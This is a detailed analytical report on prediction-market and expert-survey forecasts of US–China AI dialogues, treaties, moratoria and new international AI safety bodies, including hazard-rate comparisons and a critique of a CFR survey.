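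On 19 May, three days before the AI channel contract's deadline, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that he was confirming earlier remarks by Bessent. A dialogue met the contract's definition, but the announcement had to come from the American side. Yes holders could argue that Bessent, as treasury secretary in the Trump administration, had already made it. No holders could point out that Beijing had presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit while Washington had issued no parallel statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes. How Polymarket settled the contract is unconfirmed.

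The White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel itself on 25 September, four months after the deadline. A trader who bought Yes in May because the two governments seemed ready to talk was right about that, and may have lost the stake anyway because of the date or because of who made the announcement. The 8% was never an estimate of whether a channel would exist. By 18 May it covered only the four days that remained, and a chance of 8% every four days would add up to about 46% within a month. (Nobody should take that figure literally, since governments save their announcements for summits.)

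Even a clear Yes would have been weak evidence about a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a dialogue in which the two countries would compare how they assess and reduce specific risks, and stresses that this would not be a negotiation.

Future contracts on an AI treaty will probably have the same problem with wording, even if they attract a lot of money. Traders had put nearly $354 million into Polymarket's contracts on a US–Iran peace deal by June 2026, when the two governments announced an agreement. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, reports that traders kept arguing over whether it was a "permanent peace deal".

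### Shared tests and a new organisation

One step up from talking, the two governments could agree on how to test models. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed a 25% chance on 9 May 2026 that they would do so by the end of 2027. ("Track 1" means talks between officials, as opposed to academics or retired diplomats.)

To meet the criteria, the governments must publish a joint statement, or matching statements within 24 hours of each other, endorsed by officials of cabinet rank or their direct deputies. They must commit to one named set of tests or evaluation procedures. Recognising each other's national standards isn't enough, and a promise to develop a standard together counts only if the text already specifies the method, the thresholds or the technical details. The exchange of good practice on pre-release testing that Bessent described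 in November would fall well short. The Paris Call's common framework would too, unless Washington and Beijing separately endorsed it as a commitment to each other.

Nobody had traded in this market, so the 25% can only be its opening price. Manifold markets display a price before anyone has placed a bet because users trade against a pool of tokens that the site's software manages. The question came from an automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions. The system's rationale, printed on the same page, gives the only actual estimate there, 7%, which is less than a third of the headline figure.

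A few tokens can move a price a long way when the pool is small. Suppose a simplified pool holds 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, so the price is 50%, and the software keeps the product of the two numbers at 10,000. When a user bets 20 tokens on Yes, the software adds 20 shares of each kind to the pool, making 120 No shares. It then gives the user Yes shares until 83.3 are left, since 120 × 83.3 is about 10,000. The new price is the No shares' fraction of the pool, 120 out of 203.3, or 59%. The 20 tokens have raised the probability by nine points, and Manifold offers new users 1,000. Many of its markets on US–China relations are about that small. In Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?*, a market about chip exports and joint models, 18 traders had exchanged 446 tokens in total by May 2026.

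A new institution would be a bigger step than a shared test. In July 2026, 86 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gave a 35% chance that such a body would be formed with at least three G7 members. Any three of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US would be enough, so it could begin without the US or China. The question's title doesn't require the organisation to have powers over anyone, so a joint research centre with a small budget might qualify.

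The page also lists factors that could change the odds. It gives American opposition to safety agreements as a reason for a lower forecast, but American opposition to international oversight as a reason for a higher one. The second may be a mistake, or it may reflect the idea that allies would build something of their own if the United States refused to take part, which is roughly what some of them have been discussing since. Another listed factor is that AI disasters could force governments to cooperate. But in October 2025, 34 forecasters elsewhere on the site gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

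Since July, the leaders who signed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal have asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, and the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan took part in Macron's November meeting. But every G20 member has endorsed principles that advise against new regulatory bodies. 35% may now be a little low, because three willing governments are enough and the G20 principles bind none of them.

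### An agreement to limit frontier AI

The 9% figure is for a question with the short title "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" It appears in the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Date AIs Capable of Developing AI Software*, in a copy of the page from 4 June 2026. The short title would cover a treaty, and perhaps a non-binding political agreement that contained a limit. It doesn't mention verification.

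The 9% is an upper bound on the probability of a strong regime, because any strong regime in force before 2029 would include an agreement of this kind. A forecaster who accepts the 9% has to give a strong regime a lower probability, because two governments could easily agree on a limit without letting anyone inspect their data centres, or sign a treaty that had not yet entered into force. It is probably a good deal lower, since there is so little time to negotiate inspections and ratify a text.

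Manifold has a similar question with a much nearer deadline, in a market called *AI Singularity (props)* that covers five predictions about AI. On 10 March 2026, it showed a 6% chance of an agreement before 2027, signed by at least the US and China, that restricts frontier research and cites the risk of extinction as a reason. The market had ten traders in total across the five predictions.

This market, which an AI system manages, shows how much criteria can change after trading begins. A user had suggested adding an option for some international slowdown or solution to prevent human extinction. The system turned this into an international agreement to restrict frontier research, without naming any countries. When another user asked which major powers would count, the system gave two different rules in the same reply. Its explanation accepted an agreement between any two of eight major powers,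 a list that included Britain, France, India and Japan, but its reworded option required at least the US and China. Anyone who had bet on the first version now held a position on a far less likely event.

By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed on talks, a channel and an unwritten understanding about military AI, none of which restricts research. With five weeks left, the 6% looks too high in hindsight, though we can learn almost nothing about the traders' accuracy from one unlikely event not happening.

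### Signing a treaty and becoming a party to it

Two Metaculus questions differ only in the stage that a treaty has to reach. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether the US and China will sign one before given years. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about whether both will become parties, which normally requires ratification. In both cases the treaty only has to control *or* monitor AI development, so a treaty under which each side reported its large training runs but remained free to carry them out would presumably qualify.

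The latest forecasts for most of the dates come from October 2025, on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects questions on AI. There, 26 forecasters put the chance of signature at 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 50% by 2040. (In January 2025, a group of 19 had been considerably more optimistic.) For becoming parties, 22 forecasters gave 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. The latest available figure for becoming parties by 2040 is 36%, from Metaculus in August 2025. The years appear to mean 1 January, since the 2025 part of the question on becoming parties resolved No on that day.

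The US and China both signing a treaty by 2030 has to be at least as likely as both being parties to it by then, because states normally sign a treaty before they ratify it. They could also sign a treaty and then not ratify it. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. A state can also join a treaty it never signed, through accession, but that exception shouldn't matter much here because a treaty that restrained both countries would almost certainly need both in the negotiations from the start.

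Dividing 16 by 26, or 25 by 40, gives about 62%. Taken at face value, this means forecasters thought that if the two countries had signed a treaty by a given date, there was about a 62% chance that both had also become parties to it by then. The other 38% includes both treaties that are never ratified and treaties still awaiting ratification, which are very different cases.

The forecasts for 2035 and 2040 roughly fit the assumption that ratification is certain but always takes five years. The chance of being parties by 2035 would then equal the chance of having signed by 2030, and the two forecasts are 25% and 26%. For 2040, the forecast is 36%, against 40% for having signed by 2035. But the same assumption implies no chance of being parties by 2030, because no such treaty existed at the start of 2025, and forecasters gave 16%. They must have thought it quite possible that the two countries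 would negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty in little more than four years.

That seems optimistic. More than two years after the Council of Europe opened its far milder convention for signature, only one of the 21 signatories had ratified it. In the US, ratifying a treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Forecasters may have had a quicker procedure in mind. Governments can write an agreement that binds them as soon as they sign, which would make them members the same day, and a US president can conclude some international agreements without a Senate vote. Forecasters may also not have considered these procedures at all. The two groups were small and may not have contained the same people, so part of the gap may only reflect who answered which question.

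Past accuracy doesn't help in judging these forecasts, because the questions that have resolved were easy enough to get right by always predicting that nothing would happen. Besides the 2025 deadline, they include Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, a small conditional question in which 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The TikTok condition was met, but no treaty followed.

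### An enforced moratorium by the end of 2033

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has the strictest criteria, and its price was 23% on 25 March 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The question resolves Yes if governments halt the training of frontier systems beyond some threshold of capability, or impose strict limits on computation or capability clearly meant to prevent AGI. The policy must be binding or enforced, and it must include concrete measures such as chip controls, inspections, penalties or plans to shut down forbidden training runs. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count.

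This is close to a strong regime, except that it doesn't require the US and China to agree. The moratorium counts if all major technological powers adopt it, including at least the US, China, the EU and the UK. It also counts if only some of them adopt it but commit to enforcing it against everyone else with sanctions or export controls and with credible threats of escalation, which may include cyber or military measures. A US-led coalition that stopped its own laboratories and threatened China's would meet this second condition. Coordinated national policies can also take the place of a treaty. The 23% covers all of these possibilities, so the probability of a moratorium that China agrees to must be lower.

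Nine people had traded, and few others had much reason to correct the price, because the payout was in play money and nearly eight years away. The only comment under the market is "I hope so...", which suggests that users may bet on a moratorium because they want one.

### Comparing forecasts with different deadlines

The deadlines run from a few days to almost fifteen years, so the raw percentages are hard to compare. The last column of the table converts each forecast into a hazard rate, assuming the chance stays the same every year from the date of the reading to the deadline. The Polymarket contract is missing because its deadline was days away.

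| Outcome | Platform and date | Forecasters or traders | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared US–China testing framework by end of 2027 | Manifold, May 2026 | 0 | 25% | 16% |
| AI safety organisation with three G7 members before 2029 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 86 | 35% | 16% |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% | 3.6% |
| US–China agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | Manifold, March 2026 | 10, across five predictions | 6% | 7% |
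| Treaty signed by the US and China by 2030 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 26 | 26% | 7% |
| US and China both party to a treaty by 2030 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 4% |
| Enforced moratorium by end of 2033 | Manifold, March 2026 | 9 | 23% | 3.3% |

The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of a US–China agreement with limits differ by a factor of two. The forecast from 144 Metaculus forecasters implies a 3.6% chance per year, or about 3% between March 2026 and the end of that year. Manifold showed 6%, even though its question was narrower because the agreement had to mention extinction. The Manifold market had only ten traders, who can easily be three points off, and there was almost nothing to gain from correcting them.

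The moratorium price is harder to reconcile with the 9%. If the Metaculus rate held until the end of 2033, the chance of *any* US–China agreement to limit frontier AI would reach about 25%. A 23% price for an enforced moratorium would then leave almost no room for weaker agreements, which should be more common. The two numbers are consistent only if traders think a coalition without China is fairly likely, or expect the odds of an agreement to rise sharply around 2030 as AI systems become more alarming. Either is possible, but the market has only nine traders, so wishful betting is at least as good an explanation.

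The forecasts imply a 7% chance per year that a treaty is signed, about twice the rate for an agreement with limits. The rate is higher partly because a treaty that only monitors development would count. The smaller group also seems more hopeful than the wider Metaculus crowd. In June 2026, 106 Metaculus forecasters gave about a 40% chance that the US would restrict computing capacity before 2050, with or without a treaty. The 26 people who forecast signature had given a 50% chance of a treaty with China by a date ten years earlier. A treaty that capped computation would require the US to restrict it at home, so such a treaty could hardly be more likely than a US restriction. For the two forecasts to be consistent, most of the 50% would have to come from treaties that only monitor development or that limit something else.

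Forecasters seem confident that governments will regulate AI. In June 2026, 59 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that the US would pass a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. The US can pass such a law by itself, and protecting models from theft helps it in a race with China. Forecasters give low probabilities to rules that would require the two countries to slow down together.

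None of the questions matches a strong regime exactly, but several set an upper limit on its probability. A strong regime would make both countries parties to a treaty that controls AI development, so anyone who accepts the Metaculus numbers has to put its probability below 9% before 2029, below 16% by 2030 and below 25% by 2035. The first limit is the most reliable because it is the newest and comes from by far the largest group. The other two are based on forecasts that 22 people last updated in October 2025.

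## Whether the turn from Bletchley to Paris moved the forecasts

Forecasts of a US–China treaty on AI fell in 2025, when the summits turned from safety to competitiveness. In January, before the Paris summit, Metaculus forecasters gave a 59% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty to control or monitor AI development by 2035. By August the figure was 40%. But the evidence that Paris caused the fall is weak. A related forecast, on whether both countries would become parties to such a treaty, had hardly changed five months after the summit. The forecast for signature by 2030 later fell by more than half, even though relations between the two countries were improving.

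The table gives the community predictions for both questions. They come from saved copies of Metaculus pages, so they show the forecasts on scattered days.

| Question | Date of copy | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by the US and China | 26 Dec 2024 | Unknown | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| | 22 Jan 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| | 11 Aug 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
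| | 4 June 2026 | 31 | 12% | 36% | 45% |
| US and China both parties | 8 Oct 2024 | Unknown | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| | 26 Dec 2024 | Unknown | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| | 4 July 2025 | Unknown | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| | 11 Aug 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |

Some of these dates are less certain than they look. The first copy, of Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, has two dates, 26 December 2024 and 17 November 2025. The earlier one must be right, because forecasters in that copy still give a 1% chance of a treaty by 2025, an option that Metaculus had resolved as No by the summer of 2025. The page also has the same banner about a redesigned website that Metaculus was showing in October 2024. If the later date were right, the forecast would have recovered completely by November 2025.

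The August 2025 figures also have a second possible date, 15 October. August is more likely, because the same Metaculus page gives 7 September 2025 as the estimated date of a news report that had not yet appeared. (Only three people had made that estimate, so it could simply have been out of date.)

The June 2026 figures come from a list beside the Metaculus question *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit*. The entry is labelled "US-China AI Treaty", which could describe either the question on signature or the one on becoming parties. It has one comment. In 2025, the question on signature also had one, while the question on becoming parties already had three.

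### Paris, the election and the Action Plan

On 4 July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 19% chance that both countries would be parties to a treaty by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035, almost exactly what they had given the previous autumn. Their forecast for 2040 had risen by three points. If Paris had caused the fall in the signing forecast, these forecasts should also have dropped after February 2025, because someone who becomes less confident that two countries will sign a treaty should also become less confident that they will be parties to it.

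The figures for 2030 and 2035 had both fallen by 11 August. In the preceding five weeks, the White House published its AI Action Plan and Li Qiang presented China's rival programme in Shanghai. If a single event lowered both series, it probably happened then. The plan's content also makes it a likelier cause than the Paris summit, because it set out what the US government intended to do, whereas in Paris the US only declined to sign a declaration.

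Paris could still have had a delayed effect. Metaculus forecasters don't have to update on a schedule, so someone who became more pessimistic in February may not have returned to the question until July. The drop in the second series is also small, between three and five points among about 22 people, so a few updates could have produced it even if the Action Plan had no effect.

Trump's election is another possible cause. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes his inauguration as the start of a new American approach that promotes innovation and tries to keep regulation from holding the industry back. Forecasters had good reason to expect this from November 2024. Yet the Metaculus forecasts for becoming parties were the same in late December as four weeks before the election, and on 22 January,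 two days after the inauguration, Metaculus forecasters were as hopeful about signature as in December.

The three percentages may be the same on both dates only because nobody had updated their forecasts. This makes them weaker evidence that the election or the Paris summit had no effect, although the small changes between December and July show that at least one forecaster had revised a forecast by July.

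### What elapsed time explains

A forecast with a fixed deadline should decline even if nobody changes their mind, because less time remains for the event to happen. At a constant hazard rate, the new probability is 1 − (1 − old probability)^(time left now ÷ time left then). The start of 2030 was 4.94 years away on 22 January 2025 and 4.39 years away on 11 August. A forecast of 35% in January should therefore have fallen to 1 − 0.65^(4.39/4.94), or about 32%, by August.

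The next table applies the same correction to every date. The expected values for June 2026 start from the actual values for August 2025.

| Signed by | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025, expected | Aug 2025, actual | June 2026, expected | June 2026, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 32% | 26% | 22% | 12% |
| 2035 | 59% | 57% | 40% | 37% | 36% |
| 2040 | 71% | 70% | 50% | 48% | 45% |

The 2030 forecast fell by nine points between January and August 2025, and elapsed time accounts for about three of them. It accounts for only two of the 19 points by which the 2035 forecast fell, and one of the 21 for 2040. Over the next ten months, the 2035 and 2040 forecasts fell by roughly as much as elapsed time would explain, but the 2030 forecast fell by far more.

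News can hardly explain the second fall. Between August 2025 and June 2026, Trump and Xi met twice, the US rejoined the summit declaration in New Delhi, and China's foreign ministry confirmed an official dialogue on AI. A forecaster who lowered the forecast because of the Paris summit should have raised it somewhat after these events.

A better explanation is that a constant hazard rate is the wrong model for a treaty. It assumes that the two governments are as likely to sign next week as in any other week, but they have to negotiate first. Suppose negotiations always take three years. Talks must then begin by the start of 2027 for a treaty to be signed by the start of 2030. That left 1.94 years for talks to begin as of January 2025, 1.39 years as of August, and 0.58 as of June 2026. If the chance per year that talks begin is constant, a forecast of 35% in January 2025 should have fallen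 to 27% by August and 12% by June 2026. The actual forecasts were 26% and 12%.

The close fit is partly luck, because the only reason to assume three years of negotiation rather than two is that three fits better. With two years, the same calculation gives 30% and 21%. Still, forecasters could have produced every figure for 2030 by ignoring all political news and adjusting only for the passage of time. For 2035, however, the three-year assumption predicts 56% in August 2025 and 51% in June 2026, far above the actual 40% and 36%.

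The lower figure for 2030 also resolves an apparent disagreement on Metaculus. In October 2025, the small group forecasting signature seemed much more hopeful than the larger crowd forecasting a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI. By June 2026, the group's forecast was 12%, or about 3.5% per year, nearly the same as the 3.6% per year implied by the crowd's 9% before 2029. The older forecast of a 16% chance that both countries would become parties by 2030 now looks too high as well, since it exceeds the newer 12% chance that they will even sign.

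A strong regime in force by 2030 would need both signatures before then, so anyone who accepts the June figure has to give it less than 12%. In June, 110 forecasters gave 5% to a stricter Metaculus question with the short title "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?". A strong regime would almost certainly involve such a treaty, so 5% is a better upper limit. It also comes from three and a half times as many forecasters.

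### New forecasters

The number of people who had answered the question on signature rose from 19 in January 2025 to 26 by August. The seven newcomers alone could explain why the median forecast for 2035 fell from 59% to 40%, even if nobody changed their mind. The median of 19 forecasts is the tenth lowest. If all seven newcomers gave low forecasts, the new median would lie between the original group's sixth and seventh lowest. If those two forecasts had been near 40% all along, the median would have dropped to about 40%. Since recent forecasts count for more, fewer than seven newcomers might have been enough.

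This requires the original forecasts to have been widely spread, as they usually are on questions of this kind. For example, Metaculus' *Will any regulatory body ban the deployment of AI agents within an OECD country* (2025) had ten forecasters, with a median of 28% and a range from 5% to 80%. Metaculus normally uses this range to show the middle half of the forecasts, so even the moderate forecasters differed by as much as a factor of 16.

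The newcomers may have been sceptics about treaties in general. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on a related Metaculus question, *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), put the chance of an American signature before 2031 at 5%. At about the same time, the 26 people on the other question gave a 26% chance that both the US and China would sign a treaty on AI development by 2030. The two figures don't contradict each other, because autonomous weapons are a separate subject and Washington has military reasons to refuse a ban on them. But if some of those 48 had joined the smaller group, they might well have lowered its median.

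The sizes of the falls also count against a purely political explanation. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so forecasters who blamed his administration should have cut the chance of a treaty more sharply before 2030 than for the years after. In January 2025, the forecasts implied a 37% chance that the two countries would sign between 2030 and 2035 if they hadn't signed earlier, since (59 − 35) ÷ (100 − 35) is 0.37. By August, the same calculation gave 19%, about half the January figure. The chance of signing before 2030 had dropped by less than a fifth after adjusting for elapsed time.

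There is a political reading of this too. A forecaster might have decided that Paris and the Action Plan had ended the safety agenda for good, under any president. That would explain a large cut for the 2030s. It sits badly with June 2026, however, when the implied chance for 2030 to 2035 was back up to 27%. (Each percentage is a median from a group whose members may not have answered for every date, so calculations across dates are rough.)

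### Forecasts from before Bletchley

Both treaty questions opened in March 2024, four months after the Bletchley summit, so their forecasts can't show whether Bletchley raised expectations. Any drop after Paris is therefore harder to interpret, because it may only have undone an earlier rise.

The nearest thing to a baseline is a set of forecasts from a two-day workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute in spring 2023. About twenty people took part, a mix of professional forecasters and specialists in AI or policy, and an average of five or six answered each question. Their median forecast was a 16% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open with the other about large training runs. They gave an 8.5% chance that the American president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025, and a 5% chance that China's would.

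The forecast chance of signature by 2030 was 16% before Bletchley, 35% between Bletchley and Paris, and 26% afterwards. Paris may have lowered hopes, but the earlier rise is weak evidence that Bletchley raised them, because the 16% comes from a workshop that asked a different handful of people about a narrower treaty. The Metaculus question also accepts treaties that control AI without any exchange of information about training runs. Either difference could account for the 19-point rise. At a constant hazard rate, the workshop's 16% would have fallen to about 9% by June 2026, not far below the 12% on Metaculus that month, so forecasters in 2026 were about as pessimistic as the workshop had been three years earlier.

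Another Metaculus question did open before the summit, on 8 October 2023. *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative AI systems* (2023) concerns a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and has a deadline of the end of 2029. In a copy from either December 2024 or February 2025, the forecast was 50%, with 69 forecasters. In June 2026 it was 42%, with 86 forecasters. The passage of time alone would have lowered the forecast to 39% or 40%, so expectations for an agency had not really fallen.

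*Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force by May 30*, a Manifold market, was similarly steady. It stood at 66% in June 2025 and 64% that December, although the shorter time remaining should have lowered it to about 56%. Its criteria explicitly allow a body without the US or China. The market had only about twenty traders, so the steady price probably reflects inattention more than confidence. A 64% chance of such a body by May 2027 is hard to reconcile with the 42% that Metaculus forecasters later gave for a similar body by the end of 2029.

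These two forecasts held steady, which is some evidence for a political explanation after all. Forecasts of outcomes that depend on Washington fell in 2025, while forecasts of outcomes that other countries could bring about without it held up. American policy would have that effect, though the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the Paris summit from that of everything else the administration did.

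Well before Paris, Bletchley had also led to less than its supporters wanted. The Metaculus question on whether leading institutions at the summit would make concrete and meaningful safety commitments resolved No. In another Metaculus question, *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* (RyanBeck, 2023), forecasters predicted how many developers that had published policies for Bletchley would say by the end of 2024 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct. The answer was one. Anyone who followed these results had reason to expect less from international promises by January 2025, but the treaty forecasts had not fallen.

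### The forecasts in 2026

The Metaculus question on a new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members has more readings than the treaty questions, but those readings are erratic.

| Date of copy | Forecasters | Chance before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 34 | 46% |
| 3 October 2025 | 40 | 40% |
| 14 October 2025 | Unknown | 45% |
| 15 October 2025 | 44 | 40% |
| 4 June 2026 | 90 | 49% |
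| 19 July 2026 | 86 | 35% |

The forecast had probably been higher still in early September 2025. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) was a question about this forecast that opened on 3 September. Its author presumably chose 52% because the forecast was near that level. The question resolved No. One month later, a list beside Metaculus' *Will Extinction Rebellion, or a splinter group, be declared a terrorist organisation* (2019) showed a 40% chance of a new organisation.

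That would be a fall of about 12 points in a month. Kratsios spoke to the Security Council that month, so this fall also has a plausible cause. But the copies from 14 and 15 October differ by five points with no comparable event between them, more likely because one copy was out of date or a few people had just answered. Nearly any change in these forecasts can be matched to some political event.

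If the dates in the last two rows are right, the forecast fell from 49% to 35% in six weeks, and the number of forecasters fell by four. That number normally only grows, so the 35% forecast may date from before June, and the copy may just have a later date. In that case, the forecast rose by 14 points by June 2026, after the thaw between Trump and Xi had begun. We can't tell from these copies whether forecasters were becoming more or less hopeful that summer.

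The passage of time alone should have lowered a forecast of 40% in October 2025 to about 32% by mid-July, and one of 46% in September to about 37%. So even if the forecast had really been 35% in July, elapsed time would be enough to explain it.

All readings of these questions date from 19 July 2026 or earlier, so the forecasts cannot reflect the US–China incident channel, the G20's Carolina Principles, the Finnish–Norwegian appeal or anything from November, and they can hardly reflect the break-in at Hugging Face. The 2023 workshop suggests how strongly forecasters might react to AI incidents. Its participants gave the US a 10% chance of restricting the computation used in training runs by 2025 if no moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 30% if one did. They set a low threshold for a "moderate catastrophe". A disaster would count if it led a head of state or senior minister from one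 of the Security Council's five permanent members to express concern in public. They gave an 80% chance of such a disaster by 2030.

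## What surveys of experts found

Most foreign-policy experts expect the rules for AI to be fragmented in 2035. The best evidence is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation, which received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports that more than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance to have little coherence. CFR also asked how likely a binding treaty with verification is, but the text of the article does not give the answers. The survey is therefore more useful for learning what experts think a treaty would depend on than for estimating how likely one is.

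### The question about a treaty

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked respondents how likely it is that a multilateral treaty with binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI will be in force by 2035. The treaty must also have a way to verify or enforce compliance that goes beyond voluntary reporting, which CFR compared to the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such a treaty is closer to a strong regime than what most questions on forecasting platforms describe.

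Some treaties well short of a strong regime would still count. Neither the US nor China has to join. A treaty could cover only deployment, for example by requiring tests before release, and leave training unlimited. One with penalties but no inspectors might also count, because CFR required verification *or* enforcement. Respondents should therefore give a strong regime by 2035 a lower probability than they gave a treaty that meets CFR's criteria, perhaps much lower.

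The Council of Europe convention requires its parties to report to a standing conference, which is literally more than voluntary reporting. A lawyer who expected the convention to enter into force could therefore have answered "very likely". The comparison with the IAEA suggests that CFR meant something much stricter, but some respondents may have read the question differently.

The treaty question was in the third of four sections, and 119 people answered only the first two, so at most 243 people answered it.

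### Why "unlikely" is not a percentage

Respondents chose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and CFR attached no numbers to them. Someone who thinks the chance is 15% could reasonably choose either of the two lowest answers. The middle answer, "neither likely nor unlikely", could mean that a respondent thinks the chance is 50% or has no idea.

Even a complete set of answers would not give a reliable percentage. The table shows two ways of converting 100 invented answers into a percentage. One spaces the five answer options evenly, and the other assumes that people who choose the lower options mean very small chances.

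| Answer | People (invented) | Evenly spaced | Low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 40 | 10% | 1% |
| Unlikely | 35 | 30% | 10% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 15 | 50% | 40% |
| Likely | 8 | 70% | 65% |
| Very likely | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| **Average** | | **29%** | **17%** |

Nothing in the answers shows which conversion is right, and the two averages differ by twelve points.

Verbal answers are least informative about small probabilities. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance to a US–China treaty limiting AGI before 2030. Many people would call that "very unlikely", but they would also use those words for a chance of one in a thousand. An estimate of total risk could depend on which probability they meant.

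Defining the words would help. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2024* (2024), an annual report from another US think tank, the editors rated their own list of risks from "low" to "high" and defined "medium" as a roughly 50/50 chance within the next year. Readers still have to guess what probability "low" represents.

Answers in words can still show changes over time. If CFR asked similar people the same question in 2028 and more of them chose "very unlikely", we could conclude that expectations had fallen, but not by how many percentage points.

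### How coherent experts expect AI governance to be

Respondents did give numbers when CFR asked about governance in general. They used a slider to score how coherent it would be in 2035. A score of 100 meant that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and the lowest score meant that each has its own competing framework. The mean was 32 and the median 29. About 52% of respondents gave a score below 30, and fewer than a fifth gave 50 or more.

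Brandt and Segal must have reversed the scale when they reported the results. They treat low scores as low coherence, but zero on the original slider meant fully *coherent*, so a score of 32 on it would have been a hopeful answer. They seem to have done the same with a question about how many actors will be able to build frontier AI. Zero was the concentrated end of that slider, but they describe people who expected concentration as scoring above 50.

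The median of 29 describes a state of the world, not a 29% chance of a strong regime, although the fully coherent end of the scale sounds much like one. Two respondents can give almost the same score while disagreeing about how likely a strong regime is. Suppose one is certain that governance will be a patchwork worth 32 points, which leaves no chance of a strong regime. Another sees a 10% chance of full coherence, worth 100 points, and a 90% chance of a patchwork worth 25. The second respondent's average is 32.5, so both would put the slider in almost the same place.

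The scores show that these experts rarely expect the major countries to come under shared, enforced rules. Many of them may still expect a good deal of weaker cooperation, such as common tests or alert channels. CFR also asked how confident they were, and Brandt and Segal report that most had modest confidence in predicting so far ahead.

### The route through Washington and Beijing

CFR asked who would most likely be behind a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. Respondents could choose a US–China bilateral agreement, the US and its close partners, the EU, a UN-led process, a Global South coalition, a private initiative that states later adopted, or something else. The US–China agreement got the most votes, and Brandt and Segal say respondents also expected the EU to be important.

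With seven options, the top answer could in theory have won with 15% of the votes. Even a larger share would not measure how likely respondents thought that answer was. If every respondent gave the US–China route a 30% chance and each alternative less, all of them would choose it, even though each saw a 70% chance of something else.

The question also assumes that a framework has emerged, so it doesn't measure how likely one is. In a shorter piece, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call a US–China agreement "a dim prospect" given relations between the two countries, though this is their own judgement and not a survey result. Given the September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, they may have been a little too pessimistic about first steps, but not necessarily about a treaty.

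Another survey result makes the US–China route look less adequate. Most respondents (54%) expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to build frontier AI by 2035. An agreement between two governments would then leave most developers uncovered, unless the two persuaded or forced the rest to comply. The other 46% expected only two or three actors to have the capability, in which case a bilateral agreement might cover nearly all of frontier AI. Brandt and Segal do not compare the two sets of answers, so it is unclear whether the people who chose the US–China route were mostly in the second group.

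War would probably block this route to an agreement. In CFR's survey, 53% of respondents said that a military conflict or acute crisis between the US and China would make AI governance more fragmented.

### What experts expect from an accident

CFR asked respondents to imagine an AI accident or security incident with international repercussions within the next three years. More than 70% thought it would make governance more coherent and only 9% expected it to make little difference, so at most about a fifth thought it would drive countries further apart.

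CFR asked respondents to rate the effect of each of seven events separately, assuming it happened. Respondents did not rank the events or estimate how likely an accident was, so Brandt and Segal go beyond the survey when they write, in their shorter piece, that more than 70% of respondents call a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change". The result also concerns coherence in general, so an accident that led only to better incident reports would fit the majority's answer as well as one that led to a treaty.

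The same list included a binding treaty or framework, and again more than 70% said it would make governance more coherent. It is odd that the figure wasn't close to 100%, since coherent governance almost means having common binding rules. This may be because CFR asked about a treaty being *adopted*, which can happen long before it applies to anyone. Respondents may also have imagined a treaty without the US or China. 43% thought a treaty would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI among fewer actors. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which tries to limit how many states have nuclear weapons.

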